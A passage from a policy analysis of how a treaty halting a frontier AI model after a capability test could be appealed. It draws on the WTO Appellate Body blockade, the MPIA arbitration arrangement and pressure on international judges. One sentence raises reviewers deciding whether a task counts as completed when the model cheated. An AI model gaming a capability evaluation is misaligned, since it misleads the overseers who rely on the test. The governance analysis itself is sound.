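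These figures describe what developers outside the halt may gain. The halted model's weights are frozen, so it doesn't follow the trend, though people may still find better ways to use it. The trend comes from a series of new models by several companies, none of them under a halt. If the agreement also limits the rivals' training, they should progress more slowly than the trend in the table. Progress is also uneven, so a rival might release nothing during the appeal or make a large jump.

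The formula still gives a rough idea of how long a lead would last. If the halted model can complete tasks 1.7 times as long as its closest rival, and the rival improves at the general pace, a 90-day appeal would use up the whole lead. A 30-day appeal would use up about a third of that time. Speed therefore matters a good deal to the developer, even if the developer wins. It matters less for the evidence, because reviewers can test the preserved model just as well on day 90 as on day 10.

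### A timetable for the invented case

The timetable below assumes that the halt stays in force unless the reviewers lift it. It also assumes that the reviewers are already appointed, a second laboratory is on call, and the declaring body has kept enough unused tasks for another test. Without these preparations, the appeal could spend weeks in a queue, as the appeal over Indonesian import licences did.

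| Day | Step | Safe to shorten? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The declaring body orders the halt, preserves the model and hands over the test records | Already immediate |
| 1 | The review body assigns three reviewers and draws the second laboratory by lot | Already immediate |
| 3 | The developer files a short appeal and asks the reviewers to lift the halt | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| 5 | The reviewers give an interim ruling and set the default for a missed deadline | Yes, by a day or two |
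| 1–7 | The developer's engineers inspect the tasks and logs in a secure room | No |
| 8–21 | The second laboratory repeats the test with new tasks | No |
| 22–25 | Both sides study the new results and respond in writing | No |
| 26–27 | The reviewers hold a hearing, with one day for each side | Yes |
| 30 | The reviewers announce the decision with brief reasons | Only in a simple case |
| 60 | The reviewers publish their full reasons | No need |

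The interim ruling can come early because the reviewers need only a rough view of the evidence and of the harm on each side. Five days is still ambitious, since ICC emergency arbitrators usually need 15 to 19. The engineers keep inspecting after the ruling, and if they find a leak on day 6, the developer should be able to ask the reviewers to reconsider.

The inspection needs the full week because searching the training data for reworded tasks is slow. If the engineers had only a day, they might find one leaked task and miss the other two.

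The re-test takes two weeks, almost half the timetable. Suppose the second laboratory runs 20 new tasks and repeats 5 of the old ones, and two people each spend four hours grading each of the 25 attempts. That takes 200 hours, or one working week for five graders. The other week is for checking the set-up, agreeing on the scoring and running the model.

The laboratory could reduce the grading by using fewer tasks. With 10 new tasks instead of 20, the parties could require 20 successes out of 30 in the two tests combined. The false-alarm rate for a model at the 50% trigger would be about 5%, up from 4% with the longer test. The chance of correctly confirming a halt for a model with a true rate of 65% would fall from 57% to 51%. The parties might accept this fairly modest loss if they choose the shorter test before the dispute. Skipping the set-up checks would be much more dangerous, because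 results from the wrong version of the model would be useless however many tasks the laboratory ran.

The four days for responses match the 96 hours that the law of the sea tribunal settled on. Without them, the developer's first chance to answer the new results would be at the hearing, and the reviewers might miss a fault that its engineers could have explained. The hearing can be shorter, or held by video, if the written responses leave little in dispute.

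Publishing the full reasons after the decision saves time but is risky, because reviewers sometimes discover while writing that an argument doesn't work. On day 30 they should at least identify the ground that decided the case and the evidence for it. The full reasons can follow a month later, mainly to guide the declaring body and other developers in future cases.

Thirty days is an optimistic target, because none of the forums above routinely settles a dispute about a complex scientific test that quickly. The most likely cause of delay is a second test result so different from the first that a third laboratory has to run another test. The agreement could allow one 14-day extension for that third test, though the extension would cost a wrongly halted developer another $700 million.

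## How one state blocked the WTO Appellate Body

The thirty-day timetable depends on the reviewers already being in office. At the WTO, all seven seats on the Appellate Body are empty because the United States has blocked appointments since 2017. A government that loses a case can still appeal, but nobody can hear the appeal, so the ruling against it has no legal effect. Trade lawyers call this an *appeal into the void*.

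### The veto that remained

A WTO dispute begins with talks between the governments. If the talks fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, which hears the case and writes a report. The report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, a meeting of all WTO members, adopts it. It decides by reverse consensus, so a report fails only if every government rejects it, including the one that won.

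Either side can prevent this by appealing before the meeting adopts the report. The governments must then wait for the Appellate Body's own report, as the Hinrich Foundation (2025) explains. Three of the body's seven members hear each appeal. Members serve four-year terms, and governments appoint them by consensus, so a single objection can block an appointment.

| Decision | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
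| Setting up a panel, first request | The accused government |
| Setting up a panel, second request | Only all governments together |
| Adopting a panel or appeal report | Only all governments together |
| Appointing an Appellate Body member | Any one government |

On 24 November 2026, the United States blocked Brazil's request for a WTO panel on US tariffs (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil*). If Brazil asks again, the United States can't block the panel alone.

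Before 1995, a losing government could veto the ruling against it. The negotiators who founded the WTO abolished that veto, so panel rulings would take effect automatically, and created the Appellate Body partly to protect governments from bad ones. But they let any government veto appointments to the Appellate Body.

The Appellate Body has seven seats with staggered four-year terms, so a seat falls vacant about every seven months if nobody serves a second term. An appeal needs three members to hear it, and a government that blocks every replacement can bring the body below that number in two to three years. The United States took about two and a half years. The Obama administration had refused to reappoint particular members but let others take their seats, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Trump administration blocked all appointments. By September 2018 four seats were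 empty and only three members remained.

Pauwelyn and Zhang warned in 2018 that only one member would remain by December 2019 if the vacancies stayed unfilled. Two terms ended together that month, leaving one member, and from 11 December the Appellate Body could no longer decide appeals. The last member's term ended in 2020, and the Biden administration continued the block. Governments had been appealing 68% of panel reports on average.

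### The US objections

According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, the US complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let members work on cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on questions it didn't need to decide, reviewed the meaning of national laws, and treated its past rulings as binding.

The complaint about deadlines is accurate, since appeals were running late before the United States began blocking appointments. Defenders of the Appellate Body reply that the United States made the delays worse by keeping seats empty.

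The complaint about expired terms is also accurate. The Appellate Body's own working procedures let members whose terms had expired finish appeals they had already begun, so that cases didn't have to start again with someone new. The United States argues that only governments can decide who serves. Both positions are reasonable, and one sentence in the treaty could have settled the matter. The Appellate Body's defenders respond to the complaint about unnecessary opinions by pointing out that WTO rules require it to address every issue the parties raise.

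The most serious complaint is that the Appellate Body made new law. In *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025), the US Trade Representative's office objected to interpretations that depart from the agreed text and then serve as precedent. It said limits on the reviewers protect the United States from rules "that the U.S. Congress has not approved".

Disputes over a practice called zeroing illustrate this. Governments may charge anti-dumping duties on goods that a foreign company sells abroad for less than at home. When US officials calculated the average price difference, they counted the difference as zero for any sale above the home price. If an exporter sold one machine $10 below its home price and another $10 above, the average difference would be nothing, but zeroing would make it $5. The anti-dumping agreement requires reviewers to accept a measure that rests on any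 permissible interpretation of the text. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) cites rulings in which the Appellate Body held that no permissible interpretation allowed zeroing. The United States thought it had never agreed to give up the practice.

Defenders of the Appellate Body mainly reply that, under WTO rules, the dispute system is also meant to provide security and predictability, which is difficult if each panel interprets the same sentence differently. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* reports that panels have continued to rely on the Appellate Body's interpretations since it stopped sitting. This supports the defenders, because panels evidently find the old rulings useful, but it also supports the American claim that those rulings work as precedent.

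In October 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, proposed a decision to meet many of these complaints by restating the 90-day limit and declaring that rulings do not create precedent. The United States did not accept it, arguing that governments first had to understand why the Appellate Body had departed from existing written rules. A Korean newspaper article, 도's *이러려고 7년을 막았나*, suggests another motive: Washington wanted to stay free to protect US industries and used the block as leverage. The two motives are compatible, since a government is most likely to notice overreach in rulings that it loses.

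Colombia regularly asks, on behalf of 130 WTO members, to start filling the Appellate Body's vacant seats. The United States blocked the request for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026). The United States argues that repeating the request does nothing for reform. Colombia replied in June that governments must fill vacancies as they arise, whether or not they are discussing reform (Kanth, 2026, in *Trade*). The United States had gone further in April, saying governments should first consider "whether it is possible to achieve a reformed system" (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026).

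The Dispute Settlement Body met again on 27 October and 24 November but appears to have made no appointments. In late October the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said reform talks were moving "much more slowly than we'd like", according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

### The Inflation Reduction Act case

The Inflation Reduction Act, a US law passed in August 2022, offered extra tax credits to renewable energy projects that used American materials. To qualify, a project had to use only American steel and iron for certain parts. It also had to use a minimum share of American components, which started at 40% and was to rise to 55%. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on buying domestic goods, and China complained in March 2024.

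According to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), the United States did not dispute that the credits broke the rules. Its only defence was an exception for measures that protect public morals, which it said included American norms against unfair competition. The panel rejected this defence on 30 January 2026. US officials had promoted the law on economic grounds, and projects with foreign steel still received the basic credit. The steel rule also excluded countries that the United States did not accuse of unfair competition.

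The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the extra credits by 1 October 2026, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. Kanth's (2026) *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* reports that at a meeting on 24 February the United States blocked appointments for the 95th time and also appealed to the empty Appellate Body. Its representative accused the panel of "flawed legal shortcuts", according to The Daily Star's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*. Alleged legal error is a normal ground for an appeal, but there was nobody to examine the claim. The October date passed without the United States having any duty under WTO rules to withdraw the credits.

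Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, who thought the exceptions for protecting health or natural resources would have given the United States a more plausible defence. Tucker believes the Trump administration didn't want to defend its predecessor's climate policy. Naidu concludes that the quality of the defence matters less when a government can keep a measure indefinitely by appealing. A state whose developer failed an AI test could ignore the evidence and concentrate on keeping the review body empty.

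The United States had used the same method in 2020, when it appealed a panel ruling against its tariffs on Chinese goods. Both the Trump and Biden administrations kept the tariffs. Other governments use this method too. Indonesia appealed a ruling on its raw material exports in December 2022. In November 2025 the EU and Indonesia both appealed a ruling on stainless steel, although the EU is a leading supporter of an interim arbitration arrangement that replaces the missing appeals. The EU says in *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026) that it had repeatedly offered Indonesia arbitration.

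### How many rulings end in the void

In September 2026, the director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 appeals into the void, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). This roughly fits the Hinrich Foundation's count of 22 by August 2025.

The best available figure for appeals filed since the Appellate Body stopped sitting in December 2019 is 25. Two other counts seem to contradict this, probably because they include earlier appeals that the Appellate Body never finished. WTO's *Dispute settlement* (2023) already listed appeals in 25 disputes as pending at the end of 2022, and Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* gives 32 for April 2025, which it attributes to the WTO.

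Many disputes still end without an appeal. *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO news item republished by EIN Presswire, reports that over the two years to March 2026, governments adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight more themselves. A government may accept a ruling because it expects to win other cases and wants its opponents to comply.

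These figures can't show how many governments accepted a poor settlement, or never complained, because the other side could appeal into the void. India and Taiwan, for example, have postponed adoption of a panel report on Indian technology tariffs while they negotiate. Throughout those talks, India can threaten to block the report by appealing.

### Appointment rules for an AI review body

If the agreement in the invented case copied the WTO's rule on appointments, one of the two states would have a reason to keep the review body empty, whether or not appeals suspended the halt. If they did, the developer's home state could keep the training going by blocking the appointment of reviewers. If they didn't, the rival state could block appointments, and the developer would lose $50 million a day, or about $18 billion a year, with nobody to hear its case.

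Appointing members by majority vote would remove the veto. At the WTO, the 130 members behind Colombia's request make up 78% of all 166, so even a three-quarters vote would have filled the seats. But a state would then have to accept binding rulings from people it voted against. A powerful state might ignore those rulings, and the WTO's voting rules could not have prevented that either. On a council of only the United States and China, each state would still have a veto, because a majority of two members requires both.

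States could instead fill the seats by lot from a list of qualified people. Each state would add its own names, and no other state could veto them, since otherwise states could block names on the list instead of appointments. An outside scientific body could check the nominees' qualifications. If 20 states each named two people and a draw filled seven seats, a given state would have no nominee on the review body about 68% of the time. The United States and China would both be without one about 45% of the time. They might refuse to sign unless each had a reserved seat. The reviewer in that seat would have to step aside when that state or its developer was a party.

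Reviewers could also stay in office until someone replaces them, as judges of the International Court of Justice do. States would keep full control over new appointments but could no longer empty the body by refusing to make any. This rule alone would probably have kept the Appellate Body working well past 2019. However, states would have to accept that a reviewer appointed for four years might stay much longer, and a state that liked the current reviewers would have a reason to block their successors. The agreement could limit the extra time to two years and require the seat to be filled by lot after that, or whenever a reviewer died or resigned and states failed to agree on a successor.

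A further safeguard is to let the original ruling stand if nobody can hear an appeal within a fixed time. At the WTO, this would have made the panel's ruling on the Inflation Reduction Act binding, which would have given the United States a reason to want a working Appellate Body. But a state would have to accept a first decision with no check on it, even though it may have signed the agreement because it could appeal. In the AI case, a rival state could also prolong a mistaken halt by blocking reviewers. The rule is therefore safer as a last resort, after another method of filling the seats has failed.

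States need a lawful way to correct reviewers who misread the agreement. WTO members can adopt a binding interpretation by a three-quarters majority, but they appear never to have done so. The United States had little chance of reversing the zeroing rulings that way, but it could block appointments to the Appellate Body without any other member's vote.

AI reviewers will face similar questions. If they ruled that a task counts as completed even when the model cheated, they would in effect lower the 50% trigger for every developer. The parties could have the power to reverse that interpretation for future findings by a two-thirds vote, without changing the decided case. This would bind outvoted states to an interpretation they had rejected. The voting threshold is hard to set. Reviewers may start ruling to please the majority if states can easily overrule them, but if overruling them is almost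 impossible, a dissatisfied state will look for other ways to apply pressure.

None of these rules stops a state from leaving the agreement. The United States has stayed in the WTO while blocking its appeals, and it might have withdrawn if it had been unable to block them. An AI agreement would need both the United States and China, so its negotiators may have to start with the rules that constrain those two states least. A rule letting reviewers stay until they are replaced is probably the easiest to accept, because both states would keep their votes on new appointments.

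## Arbitration as a substitute for a blocked appeals body

Some of the governments that want the Appellate Body back have set up a replacement for disputes among themselves. In April 2020, 19 WTO members, including the EU and China, announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). A participant that loses a panel ruling to another participant can appeal to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body, which can't hear cases. The United States has not joined, so it can still block rulings against it by appealing to the Appellate Body.

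### How an appeal avoids the void

The *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020) did not need US approval because Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules already let two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agreed. Its participants undertake not to appeal against one another to the Appellate Body while that body has too few members to sit.

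Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. They are chosen at random, according to The Brussels Times. Each participant may nominate one person for the pool. The WTO's director-general and the chairs of five WTO bodies check the nominees' qualifications, and the participants then approve the pool by consensus. A single government can therefore veto a nominee, as it can for the Appellate Body. But a veto can't empty the pool, because the arbitrators have no fixed terms and the existing pool stays in place until the participants agree to change it.

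The procedure depends on stopping the panel just before it finishes. The panel first gives its final report to the two sides in confidence. No later than 10 days before the report is due to go to the other members, either side can ask the panel to suspend its work for 12 months. Both have agreed in advance that a request from one counts as a request from both. The suspended report never reaches the meeting that would adopt it, so neither side can block its adoption by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The losing side then has 20 days to file its appeal and the report with the arbitrators. If nobody appeals, the report goes to the members for adoption in the usual way.

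The arbitrators have 90 days to rule, unless both sides agree to extend this. To save time, the arbitrators can limit the length of written arguments or suggest that a party drop its complaints about how the panel handled the facts. They rule only on the questions of law they need to answer to resolve the dispute, which meets one of the US objections to the Appellate Body. Their award is final without a vote by WTO members. If the loser ignores it, the winner can seek permission to impose trade sanctions, as with any other WTO ruling.

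### Three arbitrated appeals

Governments have taken three appeals to arbitration under Article 25, two of them under the MPIA. The third involved Türkiye, which is not an MPIA participant and made a separate agreement with the EU.

| Case | What the EU challenged | From appeal to award | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye – Pharmaceutical Products (2022), separate agreement | Rules favouring medicines made in Türkiye | About three months | Mostly for the EU |
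| Colombia – Frozen Fries (2022), MPIA | Anti-dumping duties on fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands | About 11 weeks | Mostly for the EU |
| China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights (2025), MPIA | Court orders against patent lawsuits abroad | 90 days | For the EU on the main issue, reversing the panel |

The EU and Türkiye also agreed to use the same procedure in a case that Türkiye had brought against the EU over steel, so each gave up the chance to block one ruling in exchange for the other doing the same.

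The dispute with China concerned patents on technology required by a common standard such as 5G. According to METI, Chinese courts had ordered companies in five cases over such patents not to pursue related lawsuits in other countries. The panel held that China's duties under the WTO's intellectual property agreement (TRIPS) applied only to what it did within its own territory. The arbitrators reversed this and found that China's policy of issuing such orders broke the agreement's patent rules, according to JD Supra. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) explains that the arbitrators read TRIPS as implying a duty not to frustrate the protection of intellectual property in other members' territories.

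China won the central issue before the panel but lost it on appeal, under an arrangement it had joined voluntarily. This is better evidence than the Colombian case that a powerful state will submit to such a procedure, but it doesn't show that the state will then comply. In February 2026, more than three years after the Colombian award, the EU welcomed Colombia's efforts but noted that the matter was still unresolved (EEAS).

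The 90 days also exclude the time between the panel's report and the appeal. The two sides received the report on 21 February 2025, and the EU appealed on 22 April, according to Third World Network. The award came 150 days after the report, a delay that would cost the halted developer in the invented case $7.5 billion.

Syam (2026) argues in *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* that the award's new duty could let governments attack legitimate public-interest measures that affect patents abroad. Lari-Williams reports that the United States accuses the MPIA of repeating the Appellate Body's overreach. MPIA arbitrators do follow earlier Appellate Body rulings, and the whole pool may discuss each case to keep decisions consistent, so the MPIA is unlikely to reassure states that objected to the Appellate Body for making new law.

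The WTO's director-general still counted two MPIA appeals in March 2026 (EIN Presswire), and there appears to be no later award. A second EU case about Chinese patent rulings might produce one, but its panel was established only on 19 March 2026 (Wolters Kluwer, *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel*).

### Whether the arrangement deters blocking

Cambodia joined the MPIA in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to the European Commission in The Brussels Times. The EU and its 27 member states make up 28 of the 62. China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom have also joined. The United States, India and Indonesia remain outside, and Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) does not list South Korea, Türkiye or Russia.

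The participants' share of world trade overstates how many disputes the MPIA can settle, because both sides of a dispute must be participants. If participants traded with everyone in proportion to their size, only about 36% of world trade would be between two of them. China is a participant but the United States is not, so the United States could still block the ruling on clean energy tax credits by appealing to an Appellate Body that could not hear the case.

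The arrangement has produced only two awards in more than six years. The director-general argues that the number of appeals is the wrong measure, because participants have committed themselves not to appeal into the void against one another. The US and Indonesian appeals into the void fit her argument, since each involved a state outside the arrangement. But the governments that join may be the ones that would respect rulings without it.

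A better test is whether the same government treats participants and outsiders differently. The EU went to arbitration with Colombia and China, which are both participants, but in its stainless steel dispute with Indonesia, an outsider, it blocked the ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the appeal. This suggests that the commitment matters, although the EU had another motive, since Indonesia had already blocked a ruling in the EU's favour. Settling the question would require comparing how often pairs of states blocked rulings before and after both had joined, and there are still too few rulings for that.

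In *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*, Pelc (2024) used data on trade measures between pairs of countries over time to test whether the MPIA deters its members from imposing trade barriers. He found evidence that it does and that the effect is growing. He also concluded that governments joined mainly to be able to challenge their trading partners, which makes it less likely that the members are just the most law-abiding states. However, the data cover only the MPIA's first few years, and fewer trade barriers would not prove that the MPIA prevents blocked appeals.

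### Making an award bind a halt

At the WTO, both sides in a dispute are governments, and they can replace an appeal with arbitration if they both consent. In the hypothetical case, the home state is challenging an order from the declaring body. If the review body can't sit and a group of willing states offers arbitration instead, the declaring body could ignore the award, because those states can't make commitments on its behalf.

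The AI agreement would therefore need its own version of Article 25 from the start. It should let states replace a blocked appeal with arbitration, and require the declaring body to confirm, change or lift the halt as the arbitrators decide, perhaps within a day. Otherwise, if a home state let training resume after winning in arbitration, every state outside the group would still consider it in violation of the agreement. The rival state could then respond as it would to any other violation.

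Negotiators could also copy the procedural pause. The declaring body would order the halt immediately but keep the finding provisional for three days, during which the home state could take it to arbitration. If it did not, the finding would become final. The halt would remain in force throughout, because the pause would suspend only the procedure.

A pool of arbitrators for AI capability findings would need technical specialists and access to a second laboratory. MPIA arbitrators can leave the facts largely to the panel, but an appeal about a finding of 13 successes in 20 attempts is mostly about the facts, so a pool of trade lawyers would be the wrong model.

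### When states must consent

Before a capability test, rival states don't know whose developer will be halted first, so both have a reason to accept a fair arbitration procedure. Once the result is known, the developer's home state wants a hearing and the rival state would rather let the finding stand. Arbitration would almost never happen if it needed the consent of both at that point.

The MPIA obtains consent in two stages. Governments declare a general intention to arbitrate when they join, then sign an agreement for each dispute within 60 days of the panel's creation. Okim and Akpamgbo (2025), in *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, warn that a government could assess its chances and refuse at the second stage. Setting the deadline before the panel rules limits this danger, but a government often knows when its case is weak. An AI agreement should drop the second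 stage and treat joining as consent to arbitrate every later finding. A state that leaves should remain bound for any evaluation already under way, just as the MPIA continues to apply to disputes pending when a participant withdraws.

States can still reach a deal afterwards if each has something to gain. In June 2026 the EU announced an agreement with Indonesia on the next steps in a dispute over palm oil. It includes arbitration of appeals if needed, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*, and the EU said Indonesia's pending request for sanctions would have to be suspended. The United States and China might make a similar deal if each had a developer under a halt at the same time, but a developer losing $50 million a day can't count on that.

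### If the United States or China stays out

Suppose the United States refuses to join the arbitration arrangement, while China, the EU and most other parties accept it. If the declaring body halts a Chinese developer, China can get a hearing, and the award binds the declaring body and all participants. The United States could still refuse to recognise an award that lifts the halt, and might cite the award as a reason to let its own developers train past the trigger.

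If the declaring body halts an American developer instead, no arbitrators can hear the case, and the halt continues without review. The United States would then harm its own company by staying out of the arbitration. The incentive at the WTO is the opposite, because an appeal into the void frees the losing government from the ruling. This difference depends on the rule that a halt stays in force during an appeal, and on whether the United States obeys the halt. If it doesn't, arbitration among the other states won't restrain the developer.

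The United States might also try to join only for the case in which it needs a hearing. Okim and Akpamgbo describe this problem at the WTO, where an outsider can agree to arbitrate a single complaint against a participant but can't be forced to arbitrate a participant's complaint against the outsider. The AI arrangement could require a latecomer to also accept awards about other states' developers for a set period, such as the next five years.

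Even if the United States or China did not take part, the arrangement would protect developers in the participating countries from mistaken halts and give its arbitrators experience with disputed tests. It could not resolve the most important dispute, in which the two countries disagree about the same model and only one of them has promised to accept the ruling.

### Pressure to repair the main body

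According to Lari-Williams, India objects that MPIA members will stop pressing the United States to restore the Appellate Body if the MPIA works well enough for them. Some of the EU's behaviour supports this. In January 2026 it proposed a WTO reform programme that mentioned dispute settlement only in a footnote, which said that talks should resume when "the conditions are right". The Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds no reported movement on dispute settlement reform since December 2024. The MPIA gained several members over the same period.

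The main reply is that pressure had already failed. The United States had been blocking appointments for about three years before the MPIA existed, and did not give way while its trading partners had no substitute. Pauwelyn, a trade lawyer who sat as an arbitrator in the frozen fries case, says the real choice is between a system that functions and one that governments can block at will. MPIA ministers said in March 2026 that a reformed system for all WTO members remained their priority. The arrangement is due to end once the Appellate Body is fully working again.

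Nobody can show how hard those governments would have pushed without the MPIA. A subtler form of the objection is that governments that expect reform to weaken appeals may prefer a good substitute without the United States to a weaker permanent body that includes it. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and former Appellate Body chair Van den Bossche (2025) conclude that many of the reforms under discussion would weaken appeals, though they hope to extend the MPIA to every WTO member eventually.

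If an AI agreement let the home state take the declaring body to arbitration without the rival's consent, the rival would gain little by keeping the review body empty. But a rival that foresaw this might refuse to sign the agreement unless it also had a say in choosing the arbitrators.

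## Protecting reviewers from retaliation by states

A state that can't block appointments to a review body can still put pressure on its members, who need visas, bank accounts and, after they leave, other jobs. In the hypothetical case, both governments have a motive to do this, since the home state will resent a ruling that keeps the halt and the rival will resent one that lifts it. Governments have already used most of the available methods against international judges and officials.

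| Form of pressure | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusing a second term | The United States opposed Seung Wha Chang's reappointment to the WTO Appellate Body in 2016 |
| Removal during a term | States dismissed José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons organisation, in 2002 |
| Cutting the budget | Under US pressure, WTO members capped Appellate Body members' fees for 2020 at 100,000 Swiss francs |
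| Personal sanctions | The United States froze the assets of International Criminal Court judges in 2025 and 2026 |
| Prosecution | Russia opened a criminal case against the same court's prosecutor and judges in 2023, after it issued a warrant for President Putin |
| Damage to a later career | Some judges in Strasbourg appear to have favoured their own governments when their careers were insecure |

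Passing over a former judge for a later post is the hardest form of retaliation to document, because ministries seldom explain such decisions. The political scientist Erik Voeten looked for its effects in dissenting opinions at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2008 he reported some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own government when it was a party to the case.

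### A refused second term

Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor, joined the Appellate Body in 2012. In May 2016 the United States opposed giving him a second term. It said it had reviewed the appeals he had helped decide, and it criticised several of the reports for going beyond the dispute. In one, on Argentina's financial services rules, the Appellate Body had reversed the panel on a preliminary question. That made the panel's later findings irrelevant, but the Appellate Body still spent 46 pages on the issues they had raised. The United States also complained that questions at the hearings in Chang's cases had dealt with points nobody had appealed.

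WTO rules state only that a member "may" be reappointed, so the United States was within its rights. Reappointment was also one of the few chances a government had to respond to a member's work. Chang's six colleagues replied in a letter that no report was the work of one member, and warned that linking reappointment to particular cases could damage trust in the Appellate Body's independence. Chang left at the end of the month. Anyone hoping for a second term now knew that an unwelcome ruling could prevent it, though the later reports do not show whether this changed any decision.

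### A director-general dismissed in mid-term

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2000 its member states unanimously gave him a second term, until May 2005. Early in 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanaging the organisation and called for him to leave. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was preparing its case for war.

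A motion of no confidence in José Bustani, Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, failed in the organisation's Executive Council. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The tribunal set the dismissal aside in July 2003, in Judgment No. 2232. It held that states could not have unrestricted power to end an appointment like his, because that would expose officials to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the official had a chance to mount a defence before an independent body, which Bustani had not been given. The tribunal awarded him his pay for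 the rest of the term and €50,000 for moral injury.

He did not get his job back, and by then a successor had been in office for about a year. The organisation had to pay the award, so all its members bore the cost, not just the state that had led the campaign. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave its Director-General, who runs the tests, in a similar position because the Council can recall them.

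### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Its 125 member states do not include the United States or Israel. In February 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over the court's efforts to prosecute Americans, or citizens of allies that had not accepted its jurisdiction, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. His order authorised sanctions on people involved in those efforts. The US argues that a treaty can't give a court power over citizens of countries that never joined it. However, the court's founding treaty covers crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the nationality of the accused.

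Kimberly Prost, the first UN sanctions Ombudsperson, later became an ICC judge. In 2020, she and Solomy Balungi Bossa sat on a panel that unanimously allowed an investigation into alleged crimes in Afghanistan, including by US personnel. A third judge, Reine Alapini-Gansou, belonged to the chamber that issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2024. *Judge Refuses To Block Trump’s Sanctions On ICC Judges* (Fredly, 2026) reports, based on court documents, that the United States sanctioned all three because of these proceedings. The sanctions on Prost came in August 2025, about five years after her ruling, so a reviewer may need protection long after a case ends.

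In August 2026 the United States sanctioned the president of the International Criminal Court, Tomoko Akane. Nine of the court's 18 judges were then under sanctions, along with four current or former members of the prosecutor's office, according to the Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026). The sanctions bar officials and their families from the United States and cut them off from basic financial services. Judge Prost lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. In a lawsuit, three of the judges called the effect "tantamount to the financial death penalty". Prost and Judge Bossa also had money frozen in New York accounts.

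On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cripple the court's operations unless somebody found a solution (News, *US threatens to dismantle war crimes court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). He expected allies that rely on American troops to "rein in the court" (JNS, *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague*, 2026). Eight states, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, instead issued a joint statement supporting the court.

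The US Treasury has licensed many dealings with the International Criminal Court for 180 days, so the sanctions will not take full effect until the main licence expires on 7 April 2027. A State Department fact sheet reproduced in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026) describes the delay as time for member states to show "meaningful progress" on US concerns, and says the government can adjust the licence depending on the results.

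The court has reduced its dependence on American companies by replacing Microsoft products with open-source software, and has paid staff part of their salaries in advance, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. Japan, the court's largest contributor, paid its annual share early. Diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's money, and want an answer by mid-February. Pieter Omtzigt, a former Dutch member of parliament, has urged the EU to apply its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign sanctions. Member states moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague because sanctions and visa restrictions might have kept the court's elected officials away, according to Libnanews' *CPI*.

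Litigation has helped people who assist the ICC more than it has helped the court's judges. On 23 November a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, refused to suspend the sanctions on the three judges and dismissed all their claims except that Rubio acted arbitrarily in choosing them. He said the sanctions departed sharply from American tradition but that his court was "not free to second-guess" them, according to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*. In a separate ruling that day, Furman held that the constitutional right to free speech protects Americans who submit evidence to the ICC or argue before it, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*.

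When the annual meeting opened on 30 November, members planned to discuss how to delay or soften the sanctions (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). Proposals included exempting sitting heads of state from prosecution. Human Rights Watch objects in *ICC* (2026) that meeting the US demands would in effect let Washington choose whom the court can prosecute. In any case, members could not amend the treaty by April. Infokava puts the earliest possible vote at December 2027, and states would still have to ratify the change.

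Signing an AI agreement would remove the United States' main objection, that it never consented. But the United States had signed the WTO agreements and the Chemical Weapons Convention before it acted against Chang and Bustani.

### The judicial trilemma

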